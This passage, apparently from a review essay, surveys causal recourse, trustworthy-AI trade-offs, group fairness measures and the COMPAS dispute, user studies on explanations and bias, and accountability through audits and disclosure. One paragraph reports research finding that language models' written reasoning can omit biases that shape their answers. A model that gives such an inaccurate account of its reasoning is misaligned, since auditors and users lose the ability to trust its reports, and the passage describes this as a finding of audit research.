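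These costs depend on a formula that divides each change by the variable's range in the data. By this formula, saving another $5,000 is about twice as hard for the loan applicant as getting a $10,000 rise, and many people would disagree. The savings equation also leaves out time, though someone who saves 30% of their salary would need about a year to save the extra $3,000.

The example also shows why the term "counterfactual explanation" is awkward. It shares a word with Pearl's third level, but the usual method for finding these explanations uses no causal model. Karimi and colleagues suggest calling them "contrastive" explanations instead.

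### Improving the score without improving the borrower

The applicant with the $10,000 rise gets his loan, but the calculation doesn't show whether he will repay it, because its causal model covers only the inputs and the lender's decision. König and colleagues object that causal recourse of this kind can still recommend fooling the predictive model. They imagine a hospital that uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may suppress the symptoms and get in but will be just as infectious, whereas vaccination would reduce the risk of having Covid.

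*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls an action improvement if it causes a positive change in the real outcome, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. König and colleagues propose recommending actions for their effect on the real outcome, so they add the outcome to the causal model and look for actions only among the outcome's causes. With a full structural causal model, they can estimate an action's effect on a particular individual. If they have only the causal graph and there are no hidden confounders, they can estimate the effect for people who resemble that individual in whatever the action leaves unchanged.

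Their argument appeals to the interests of both the lender and the applicant. A lender that promises to honour gaming commits itself to wrong predictions. If it makes no promise, the applicant may spend months following its advice and then discover that the lender has retrained the model. A real improvement, however, should also improve an accurate model's prediction. Their experiments support this, but they used synthetic and partly synthetic data and relied on correct causal knowledge. They add that gaming is not always bad, since what the model does may itself be morally questionable.

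Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study what happens when people act on a model's advice and the model is repeatedly retrained. If a lender's advice leads people to open dummy credit card accounts, their scores rise without any improvement in repayment. The lender's predictions get worse, it retrains, and the old advice stops working. Avasarala and colleagues design the model and the advice together, accounting for how each action affects both the other inputs and the real outcome. On real and partly synthetic credit data, this gave people less reason to game the model. Their guarantee that retraining eventually stabilizes applies to simple linear scores, and only if people do not respond to the advice too strongly.

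### Trustworthiness as stability under change

Recourse concerns one person's next step, but Ruta Binkyte and her co-authors make a much broader claim, that causal reasoning is necessary for reconciling the different aims of trustworthy AI. They first argued this in a review of existing methods, *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025). *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, makes the argument more precise by treating each aim as a requirement that a model's behaviour stay stable when something changes.

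- Fairness demands stability when a protected attribute changes. If a user asks for a recommendation letter and replaces "he" with "she", the letter should stay equivalent.
- Robustness demands stability when the setting changes, for example from one hospital to another.
- Privacy demands stability when one person's record enters or leaves the training data.
- Explainability demands stability under irrelevant changes, and a predictable and meaningful response to relevant ones.

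The last definition is narrower than the usual one because it describes only how a model behaves. In the ordinary sense, explainability also depends on whether people can understand the reasons they get.

The demands conflict because training a model for accuracy on past data leads it to use every correlation that helps, including some that involve sex or age and some that hold in only one hospital. The simplest remedies treat all these correlations alike. Forcing average predictions to be the same for men and women removes real differences in disease risk along with prejudice. If designers add random noise to protect privacy, they also obscure useful information, especially about small groups, for which the model already has little data.

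A causal graph lets designers trace each path from the protected attribute to the outcome, block the paths they judge unacceptable and keep the others. Counterfactual fairness is one of several rules based on this approach. It requires that a prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Binkyte and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, which was more likely to rate black defendants as high-risk. They suggest that a causal model might show that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods distorted the data. Designers could then correct for the policing and keep the valid predictors.

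Binkyte and colleagues concede that statistics may be enough when designers have a single aim and know in advance what will change. They argue that causal knowledge becomes necessary when several demands apply at once, because observed data alone cannot generally show which correlations are spurious. They also accept that some conflicts will remain. A path can be causal even though the law or ordinary morality forbids designers to use it. All this assumes that designers have a roughly correct causal graph, and whether they do is also disputed.

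### A simulated hospital

The 2026 paper illustrates its argument with a simulation of 6,000 patients, in which the task is to predict who will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data contain six variables: the patient's age group, a laboratory result, insurance type, the hospital, an artefact of the hospital's recording equipment, and readmission.

Age affects readmission in three ways. It changes the laboratory result, which is a legitimate clinical path. It also changes the type of insurance, which the paper treats as an unfair stand-in for age, and has a small direct effect, also treated as unfair. The hospital affects readmission through its policies and also produces the artefact, which is correlated with readmission but doesn't cause it.

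Binkyte and colleagues compared five methods on accuracy, fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability. For robustness, they trained the models on data from two hospitals and tested them on patients from a third.

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Uses age, laboratory result, insurance and artefact | Competitive on accuracy, worst on fairness, privacy and robustness |
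| Privacy noise | Adds random noise to all four inputs | Loses much accuracy, and an attacker can still infer insurance from the laboratory result |
| Fairness penalty | Drops age and penalises differences in average predictions between age groups | Strong on fairness, but loses accuracy and shifts its reliance to the artefact |
| Partly causal | Drops age, trains on six varied hospital settings, and adds copies of patients with insurance drawn as if they belonged to the other age group | Best on the unseen hospital |
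| Fully causal | Uses only the laboratory result and the hospital | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

The fully causal method's four wins are less impressive than they look. The simulation scored explainability as the share of the variation in predictions that came from causally justified inputs (the laboratory result and the hospital). A model that uses only these inputs gets a perfect score by construction, and the paper calls this result trivial and says that a sound test would need human subjects. The fairness score has a similar problem, because it measured how much predictions changed with the type of insurance, which the fully causal model doesn't use. Dropping insurance also helps with privacy, because the simulated attacker was trying to discover the patient's insurance.

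Accuracy and robustness are therefore the more informative comparisons. The fully causal model was the most accurate, but only it received the hospital's identity as an input, which may explain some of its lead. The paper counters that the designers knew to include this input because of the graph.

The partly causal method was more robust, although it had no complete graph. Binkyte and colleagues credit the variety of its training settings, which included four extra synthetic hospitals. Another reason may be that a graph can show that hospital policy matters without showing how much it matters at a hospital where nobody has measured it. In the simulation, policy raised readmissions at the two training hospitals and lowered them at the third. The partly causal method's result is encouraging for practice because designers rarely have a full graph and can more often collect data from several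 places.

The experiment uses one synthetic model with one fixed set of numbers, which the authors chose to make the conflicts clear. They ran it with five random seeds but didn't vary the graph or the strength of the effects. The results show that selective blocking can work when the graph is right, but not how often it would work on real patients.

### Clinical explanation and causability

A readmission score only predicts what will happen, but doctors usually want to change it. This is the core of the medical argument for causal explanation. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) makes the argument using the history of scurvy. In the eighteenth century, James Lind showed in a trial that lemons cured the disease. The navy took another half-century to act, and doctors went on arguing for more than a century after that,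 because the remedy kept failing for reasons nobody understood. Juice stopped working after boiling or contact with copper, and limes worked less well than lemons. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures.

Boge and Mosig conclude that a treatment needs evidence of cause and effect to be trustworthy, but that this evidence is often not enough, because people also need to know why the treatment works. They expect the same to be true of medical AI. A randomised trial can show that using a system helps patients, but if nobody knows why it helps, doctors may be unable to tell when it will stop helping. One of their examples, lithium, fits this view less well, because trials support it as a treatment for bipolar disorder and doctors prescribe it even though its mechanism remains uncertain.

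*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, collects cases in which plausible mechanisms misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. Doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs for irregular heartbeat, and the drugs increased deaths. These cases count against trusting an untested causal story, but not against causal knowledge itself, since a trial is an intervention in Pearl's sense.

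Boge and Mosig would agree about testing, since they want an explanation of an AI system's output to be a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. For example, a network might label a tissue sample as cancerous and produce a heat map of the areas that influenced that label. The hypothesis is that those areas contain tumour, and a laboratory can check it by staining the same sample for known cancer genes. This connects an explanation of the model to a fact about the patient. In the pathology studies Boge and Mosig reviewed, however, researchers had mostly not carried out such tests.

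Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, coined the word "causability" for the quality of the causal understanding that a user gains from an explanation. They modelled the idea on usability, which measures how well people can use a product. An explanation scores well if, in a particular setting, it efficiently brings an expert to the level of causal understanding the task requires, in a way the expert finds satisfying. They treat causability as a property of a person, and explainability as a property of a system because it identifies the parts of a model that contributed to an output.

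Holzinger and colleagues asked an experienced pathologist to explain a diagnosis of liver disease, probably due to alcohol. He listed about a dozen findings, such as fat in about 30% of the tissue and swollen cells near the centre of the lobules. His training had taught him how these findings relate to one another and to the disease. A heat map might highlight the same swollen cells without showing those relationships. They therefore argue that the causability of a machine's explanation can be measured only if the explanation is based on a causal model or has been mapped onto one. Their article defines causability and calls for ways to measure it, but doesn't test whether explanations with more of it lead to better diagnoses.

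Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, doubt that one kind of causal explanation will suit all of medicine. Emergency doctors look for an immediate cause that they can change, while preventive medicine deals with webs of distant causes such as diet and genes. They think feature attribution may be enough for communicating a risk, but justifying a treatment takes a counterfactual or an account of the mechanism. As a good example, they describe a system for detecting pneumonia that slightly alters a patient's chest X-ray until the model changes its diagnosis. This counterfactual is about the model, so it shows a doctor which shadows would have to disappear from the image to change the diagnosis, but not what would clear the patient's lungs.

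## The case for fairness as a separate aim

A counterfactual about a chest X-ray or the reason for a refused loan concerns one person, but complaints of unfairness are often about a pattern across many cases. Suppose a lender refuses a woman and truthfully explains that her income was too low. She still can't tell whether the lender refuses creditworthy women twice as often as creditworthy men, because that depends on everyone who applied and on who would have repaid. People who treat fairness as a separate aim conclude that somebody has to compare outcomes across groups, however good the explanations are.

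Some unfairness shows up in a single decision, as it did for the Finnish applicant. But a lender can remove sex from its model and still treat men and women very differently if other inputs, such as occupation, correlate with sex.

### Three measures that compare groups

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines several measures of fairness for scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A court chooses a cut-off and treats everyone who scores above it as high-risk. Three of the measures appear often in the wider literature, under various names.

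- Demographic parity means that the same share of each group gets the high-risk label.
- Equal error rates means that the score makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. The false positive rate is the share of people labelled high-risk among those who do not reoffend. The false negative rate is the share labelled low-risk among those who do.
- Equal predictive value means that, among people with the high-risk label, the same share of each group goes on to reoffend.

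Demographic parity suits hiring or university admissions, where the law may require organisations to accept groups in equal proportion. Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting crime and concentrates on the other two criteria. Most people would probably want to meet both at once, but this is usually impossible.

Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group that reoffends. Write PPV for the predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

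FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting. Of N people, pN reoffend, and the score flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For every reoffender it flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV other people. Dividing the number of people wrongly flagged by the (1 − p)N who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. The equation therefore holds for any score, whether a neural network or a clerk produced it.

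Take two groups of 1,000 people, and a score with a predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Others labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get the high-risk label as those in group B. The designers could lower group A's false positive rate to 0.05, but the groups would then differ on another measure. If they kept the predictive value at 0.8, the score would miss 400 of group A's 500 reoffenders. If they kept the false negative rate at 0.2, the predictive value in group A would rise to 0.94, so a high-risk label would indicate a different chance of reoffending in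 each group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score makes no errors.

The false positive rate has practical consequences. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence than low-risk ones. If the difference is 12 months, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve on average 12 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.8 months more than their counterparts in group B.

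### Why an explanation cannot choose between them

Rudin's arrest score fits on a card, and anyone can see why a prisoner got three points. But the card isn't enough to work out the score's false positive rate for a group. That rate depends on how many members of the group are young or have prior arrests, and on what they do after release, so someone has to collect that information to calculate it.

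People can understand a risk score perfectly and still disagree about which measure of fairness should take priority when the measures conflict. A defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to care about the false positive rate. A judge may care more that "high-risk" means the same thing for every defendant. They disagree about who should bear the harm from mistakes, and an explanation of how the score works does not address that question.

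Public opinion doesn't easily settle how to measure fairness either. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) asked people to rate three hypothetical models trained on medical data from two racial groups. The first performed at the level of the better-served group for both groups, the second performed at the average of the two levels for both, and the third kept the difference between them. Participants often judged equal performance to be unfair when they thought the difference was legitimate, so their choice of measure depended on their judgement about why the groups differed. Causal definitions of fairness try to make that judgement explicit.

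### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known clash between these measures concerned COMPAS, a risk score used in courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated high-risk, while those who did reoffend were about half as likely to have been rated low-risk.

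Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the score had equal predictive value for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the score was also calibrated, meaning defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides had their facts right. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. With base rates this different, a score with equal predictive value for both groups must have unequal error rates. If the false negative rates had also been equal, the false positive rate would, by the equation, have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider because the score missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. A large gap remained when the cut-off for high risk was 7 on the ten-point scale instead of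 ProPublica's 4, which some critics had called too low.

ProPublica found the gap in error rates without knowing the formula. Publishing the formula might have shown that some inputs were objectionable, but not whether courts should prefer equal error rates or equal predictive value. Chouldechova's result shows that the gap follows from the recorded base rates, which uneven policing may have distorted, and from the choice to equalise predictive value, which is open to challenge. The result therefore does not clear COMPAS of unfairness.

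### Seven claims about explanation and fairness

Many researchers have nevertheless presented explanation as a route to fairness. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) analysed 175 articles on the subject, all published from 2016 onwards. They grouped the articles' arguments into seven claims and found problems with each.

| Claim about explanation | Caveat |
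|---|---|
| It brings about fairness in general | Fairness has conflicting meanings. A readable model can be unfair, and statistics can establish some kinds of fairness without any explanation |
| It lets people report whether a model meets formal criteria | Many methods show only whether a model uses an attribute such as sex, which does not establish whether groups get equal outcomes |
| It lets people find the sources of unfairness | The search needs a prior definition of unfairness, and often strong causal assumptions |
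| It lets people reduce unfairness | Removing information about groups can favour patterns that hold mainly for the majority |
| It informs human judgement of fairness | Explanations can mislead, and the organisations that choose them have an incentive to reveal little |
| It makes people see a system as fairer | This is undesirable if the system is unfair, and people's views depend heavily on whether they got the result they wanted |
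| It lets people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common methods do not give users the cues they need, and people often follow advice too much or too little |

The second caveat probably matters most in practice. A model can disadvantage women even when a feature attribution gives sex no share of the credit. For example, a model without data on applicants' sex can give lower scores to graduates of women's colleges, and the attribution will give the credit to the college. An auditor who sees no share for sex may wrongly conclude that the model treats men and women equally. A large share for a protected attribute does not prove that a model is unfair, either. Deck and colleagues give the example of admission tests. Some families can afford coaching and repeated attempts, so the same mark may mean different things for students from different groups. A model that includes a student's group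 as an input can allow for this.

Deck and colleagues regard explanation as one tool among many. They ask anyone who claims that it helps fairness to specify which explanation method helps, which kind of fairness it improves, how it does so, and who benefits. They also warn that the makers of a biased model can produce explanations that make it look unbiased.

### Whether people notice a biased model

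Explanations might still help if they led people to notice and correct unfair decisions. Results from recent experiments are mixed and depend on what the explanation shows.

The most favourable result comes from a model that openly used sex as an input. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran a series of surveys about a loan recommendation model with 818 people, few of them experts. On test data, the model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each participant saw explanations for seven decisions, including those for a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different recommendations.

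Kaufman and colleagues report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants' answers typically vary. In one type of chart, they added the size and direction of each input's effect, which participants otherwise had to infer. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26. In a separate test, they replaced the biased model with a fairer one, and perceived bias fell by 0.33 while trust rose by 0.44. Trust moved in the right direction in both tests, falling when the chart showed more about the biased model and rising when the model was fairer.

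Two other results are less encouraging. A different design for explaining the same biased model reduced perceived bias by 0.27 and raised trust by 0.20, but barely changed comprehension. Participants' own interests had a much larger effect than any design: trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they expected the model to give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them.

Noticing bias does not necessarily lead people to correct it. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to judge, with help from a model, whether loan applicants would repay on time. The model favoured men, predicting on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university, and the model marked down graduates of women's colleges.

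Feature attributions helped participants recognise that the model was unfair when gender was visible, but not when the bias worked through the university. But in both cases, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women than those who saw only the predictions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions.

Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some of those who saw universities also learned which colleges were mostly female. With explanations, this information made participants in the university group more aware of the unfairness and led them to accept more women. Without explanations, learning about both the gap and the colleges changed their opinion of the model but did not make their decisions significantly fairer. When bias was hidden,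 people did best with both a comparison between groups and explanations of individual cases. This is good evidence for measuring fairness separately and some evidence for keeping explanations.

More information can also make matters worse. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) gave 83 people a model that predicted which law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted failure for every black man and success for everybody else. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass.

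All participants saw the same eight predictions, but with different amounts of accurate background information that had little to do with fairness. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 participants reported a problem involving race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two groups. Those with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest. None of the 83 participants correctly described how the model worked. The material omitted which inputs the model used, so the experiment shows that an apparently thorough explanation can contain no false statements and still leave out the crucial fact. It doesn't show that people would ignore a faithful feature attribution.

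Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried explaining an AI's bias to the people using it. They asked 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole under three conditions, in varying orders: without help, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's bias against one ethnic group. Without help, the average gap between black and white candidates in the rate of wrongly denied parole was 39.6 percentage points. It was 19.8 points with the recommendation alone and 17.0 with the chart added.

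The apparent improvement may be due at least partly to the number of decisions, since participants made 8 without help, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. Measured gaps tend to shrink with more decisions, even if nobody becomes fairer. With 8 decisions, each person judged only two candidates of each race who would not reoffend, so one mistake changed the error rate for that race by 50 points. If participants treated both races alike and wrongly denied parole 40% of the time, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 36 points over 8 decisions, 27 over 16 and 19 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect of the different numbers, but these figures are close enough to their results to leave the benefit of the chart in doubt. The recommendations and charts were simulated, so the chart did not describe a real model.

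Most of these participants were members of the public, but professionals may not do much better. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (European Commission, EU Policy Lab, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one designed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions, but not bias over nationality. The experiment tested human oversight, not explanation, but it suggests that correcting a model can do more to reduce bias than relying on its user to catch it.

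### Explanations that are worse for some groups

An explanation may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured the faithfulness of post-hoc explanations, meaning how well they matched the black-box model, on four datasets. Faithfulness differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Reporting only average faithfulness would hide these gaps. Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, found such gaps more likely when the model was complex and non-linear, which is when people most need a post-hoc explanation.

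Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended these tests to language models. They applied six feature attribution methods to five models, mostly using pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". They compared how faithful, stable and simple the explanations were for each gender. Of 5,040 test combinations, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference, and in 54.8% the difference was at least 0.2 standard deviations. Gaps were still common when they trained models from scratch on perfectly balanced sentences, so biased training data cannot be the whole cause.

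These percentages overstate the likely harm. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small by the usual convention, and neither gender consistently got the worse explanations. The gaps were most common when the model identified gender, a task that is rare in practice. They were less common, though still frequent, when it predicted reoffending from COMPAS data.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns of double jeopardy in medicine, where the patients most exposed to discriminatory predictions may also get the least reliable explanations of them. Doctors would then be less able to catch mistaken predictions for these patients.

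### What explanations can do for fairness

Defenders of explanation can accept all the arithmetic and reply that a gap between groups is only where an investigation starts. An auditor who finds unequal error rates still needs to know which inputs produce them. In one method, described by Daish and colleagues, the auditor measures the gap, shuffles one input's values among the people in the data so that it no longer carries information, and measures the gap again. If shuffling the university column removes most of the gap, the university is probably acting as a proxy. This method explains the group outcome, so it avoids the objection that one decision cannot reveal a pattern. However, their experiment did not try it on a real model.

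Explanations have helped flag biased predictions in tests on hate-speech detection. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) checked whether explanations of a classifier's predictions highlighted words that refer to protected groups. This check identified unfair predictions more reliably than asking either of two language models to judge whether a prediction relied on bias. Counterfactuals also revealed a dependence on race in Wachter and colleagues' law-school example.

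With language models, auditors can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that patterns in this text, especially overthinking, help predict biased answers even when the text contains no openly biased language. But the written reasoning can also omit a bias, so an auditor who relies on it can miss that bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) varied one characteristic of an input at a time and tested statistically whether the decisions changed. Across seven models and three decision tasks, it found influences that did not appear in the models' reasoning. These included gender and race in hiring, as well as others that earlier manual studies had missed, such as the formality of an applicant's writing.

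Equal outcomes are not always enough either. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) examines whether credit models that pass group tests also reason the same way about applicants from different groups. A lender could approve equal shares of men and women while judging men on their income and women on their marital status. The approval rates would look fair, and only an explanation of the decisions would reveal the problem.

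The case for explanation is strongest when one person wants to contest one decision. The Finnish applicant did not need a false positive rate to win. But there is little evidence that explanations regularly help people in his position. Deck and colleagues found proposals for what such explanations should contain but no adequate tests of them in practice. An applicant also can't count a lender's mistakes by group, because the lender holds the records. Unless the lender counts them, either voluntarily or because a regulator or a law on bias audits requires it, he may never learn that his refusal was part of a pattern.

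## The case for accountability and disclosure

A refused applicant needs somebody who can make the lender count its mistakes and act on the result. In Finland that was the tribunal, which had legal powers, and Svea Ekonomi faced no consequences for its excuses until the tribunal took up the case. People who treat accountability as a separate aim think that reasons matter mainly when somebody can demand them, reject them and impose a penalty.

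### What it takes to hold somebody to account

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens, a political scientist, was writing about European Union institutions, but researchers on algorithms have since adopted his definition.

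This definition excludes some things often called accountability. Publishing information for anyone to read does not count, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting the public before a decision does not count either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information, though some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough. He counts a ruined reputation as a consequence, as well as a fine. An ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, often cannot punish anyone but can expose a fault so that parliament acts on it.

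Explaining a model's output meets only part of one of these conditions, because a feature attribution describes the model and the lender has to explain its own conduct. A tribunal could learn from the attribution that sex lowered the score, but it would still have to ask why the lender bought that score, whether anyone checked whether it was lawful, and who decided to keep using it. The answers are in contracts, emails and minutes.

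Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, add that a forum has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. It can be hard to decide to whom a model's maker is accountable, even when the harm is clear. If a model makes more mistakes about one group, everyone in the group has faced a higher risk, but only some were judged wrongly. The maker might owe an answer to the whole group or only to those who were judged wrongly. *Transparent to whom* argues that disclosure also needs a critical audience, without which nobody can hold an algorithm's makers to account.

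### Four barriers to blame

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of Cooper's co-authors, described four barriers that keep people from being held accountable for harm done with computers. She started from the view that people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault. The barriers hide who caused the harm or who was at fault, or let that person escape the consequences.

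Helen Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability "many hands", meaning that when many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to tell who is responsible. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Programmers had made errors, engineers had left out hardware safeguards that earlier models had, and the manufacturer had dismissed early reports. Machine learning involves even more people. One team may define the task and collect the data, another may train the model, and a third may monitor it, and they often start from a model that a large company trained for general use. If the result is biased, the fault may lie with the company for failing to state its model's limits, or with the team that used the model for an unsuitable task.

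This barrier is probably the easiest to overcome. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) points out that inquiries, inquests and tribunals have often distributed responsibility for accidents with many contributing causes. Cooper and colleagues agree that tracing such harms is technically challenging but possible.

Another barrier is the belief that bugs are inevitable. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible because even a good statistical model makes errors. They imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. It will misdiagnose about 60 of every 1,000 patients, and the developers can excuse each error by saying they expected some. But people chose to accept that error rate and decided what should happen to patients when the system is wrong.

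People can also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which helps cause the death but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues see a newer version of this in appeals to mathematics, such as Northpointe's defence of COMPAS. Northpointe blamed the gap in error rates on the conflict between measures of fairness. The conflict is real, but people still chose which measure the score would meet.

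The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for damage. Cooper and colleagues add that companies use trade secrecy to keep out independent auditors, and that makers of partly automated machines often blame the user, as Tesla has done after accidents involving its Autopilot.

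Cooper and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers weakened the barriers. Many computer scientists came to expect developers to look for discrimination by models and correct it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or a fact of statistics. Cooper and colleagues hope the same will happen with privacy violations and manipulation.

### What the proposed mechanisms depend on

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) argues in *AI & Global Governance* that the complexity of machine learning does not rule out accountability. Banks and governments have had to answer for their actions for centuries, even though the brains of the people who run them are harder to inspect than any software. Investigators rely on records of who did what and why. Bryson wants developers to keep similar records of who wrote each piece of code and when, which data and software they used, how they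 tested the system, and how they monitored it after release.

Bryson gives the example of driverless cars, where the public learned within a week of each death what the car had detected and why it acted as it did. These records did not settle who should be held accountable, though. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators reconstructed, second by second, how its software had classified her. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

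A model card is a short document that helps people decide whether to use a model, whereas logs are mostly for investigators. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers proposed in 2018 that developers publish one with each trained model. It covers the model's intended and unsuitable uses, the data the developers used, and how well the model performed for different groups of people. In one of their examples, the card for a smile detector shows that the detector wrongly finds smiles on older men much more often than on other people. No explanation of the model's output for a single photograph would have revealed this. But the developer chooses the tests and reports the results, so readers have to trust the developer unless someone else can check.

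Auditors can do that checking. An organisation's own auditors can examine the data and code before release, but they work for the people they are judging. Outside auditors are more independent but often see only the outputs. Cooper and colleagues recommend audits at each stage of development, because an audit at the end may show that a model is biased without showing whether the bias came from the data, the choice of model or the way people used it.

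Outside audits can work even when nobody explains the model. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. Later that year, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested new versions and found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Programs from two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The programs may have differed for other reasons, but the result suggests that publicity was enough to make the three companies act.

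An appeal is useful only if the person knows about the decision in time and the reviewer has the authority to change it and can consider facts the model ignored. Blog of the APA (2023), published by the American Philosophical Association, notes that a computer can take in only the kinds of data it was built to receive. If a reviewer just reruns the model, an applicant with unusual circumstances will get the same answer. Organisations also need to apply the lessons of successful appeals to everyone in the same position. Otherwise they can settle with the few who complain and carry on as before.

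Bryson would make developers liable unless they can prove that they took proper care. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms to which many people contributed, so that whoever was best placed to prevent the harm compensates the victim, even if nobody can show fault. The rules differ when a careful developer's system harms somebody in an unforeseeable way, because Bryson's rule leaves the victim with the loss and strict liability makes the developer pay. Strict liability also lets the victim win without explaining what went wrong inside the model, though he may still have to show that the system caused the harm. Cooper and colleagues warn that a company can compensate victims without answering for what happened, and that a rich one might just treat the payments as a business expense.

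### Seeing inside a system without the power to change it

These mechanisms depend on disclosure, and Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford think people expect too much of it. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), they describe ten limits to the idea that seeing inside a system allows people to govern it. The most important here is that disclosure can be disconnected from power. Disclosure is supposed to shame an organisation into changing, but some organisations can tolerate shame. Ananny and Crawford's example is data brokers, who trade in personal information and have carried on despite years of calls for openness. They add that people may become more cynical if corruption continues after it is exposed.

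Organisations can also disclose in ways that prevent understanding, for instance by releasing so many documents that nobody can find the important ones. Even full access may not be enough. When Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the design and still could not say precisely where the fault lay. Systems also change, so a published model describes a system only at one moment. And disclosure leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information, which not everyone has the time and skill to do.

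Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend looking at the people and institutions around the software as well as inside the system. They still see some use in disclosure, and think access to code is sometimes necessary. Their argument is mainly conceptual, supported by examples and earlier research, so it shows how disclosure can fail but not how often. The examples also mix two kinds of failure. Google's engineers lacked understanding, though they had the power to act, while the public understands well enough what data brokers do but can't stop them. Only the data broker example supports the claim that knowledge without power is not enough. A harmful system that people could easily understand would test that claim better.

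### Robodebt, a rule that anyone could follow

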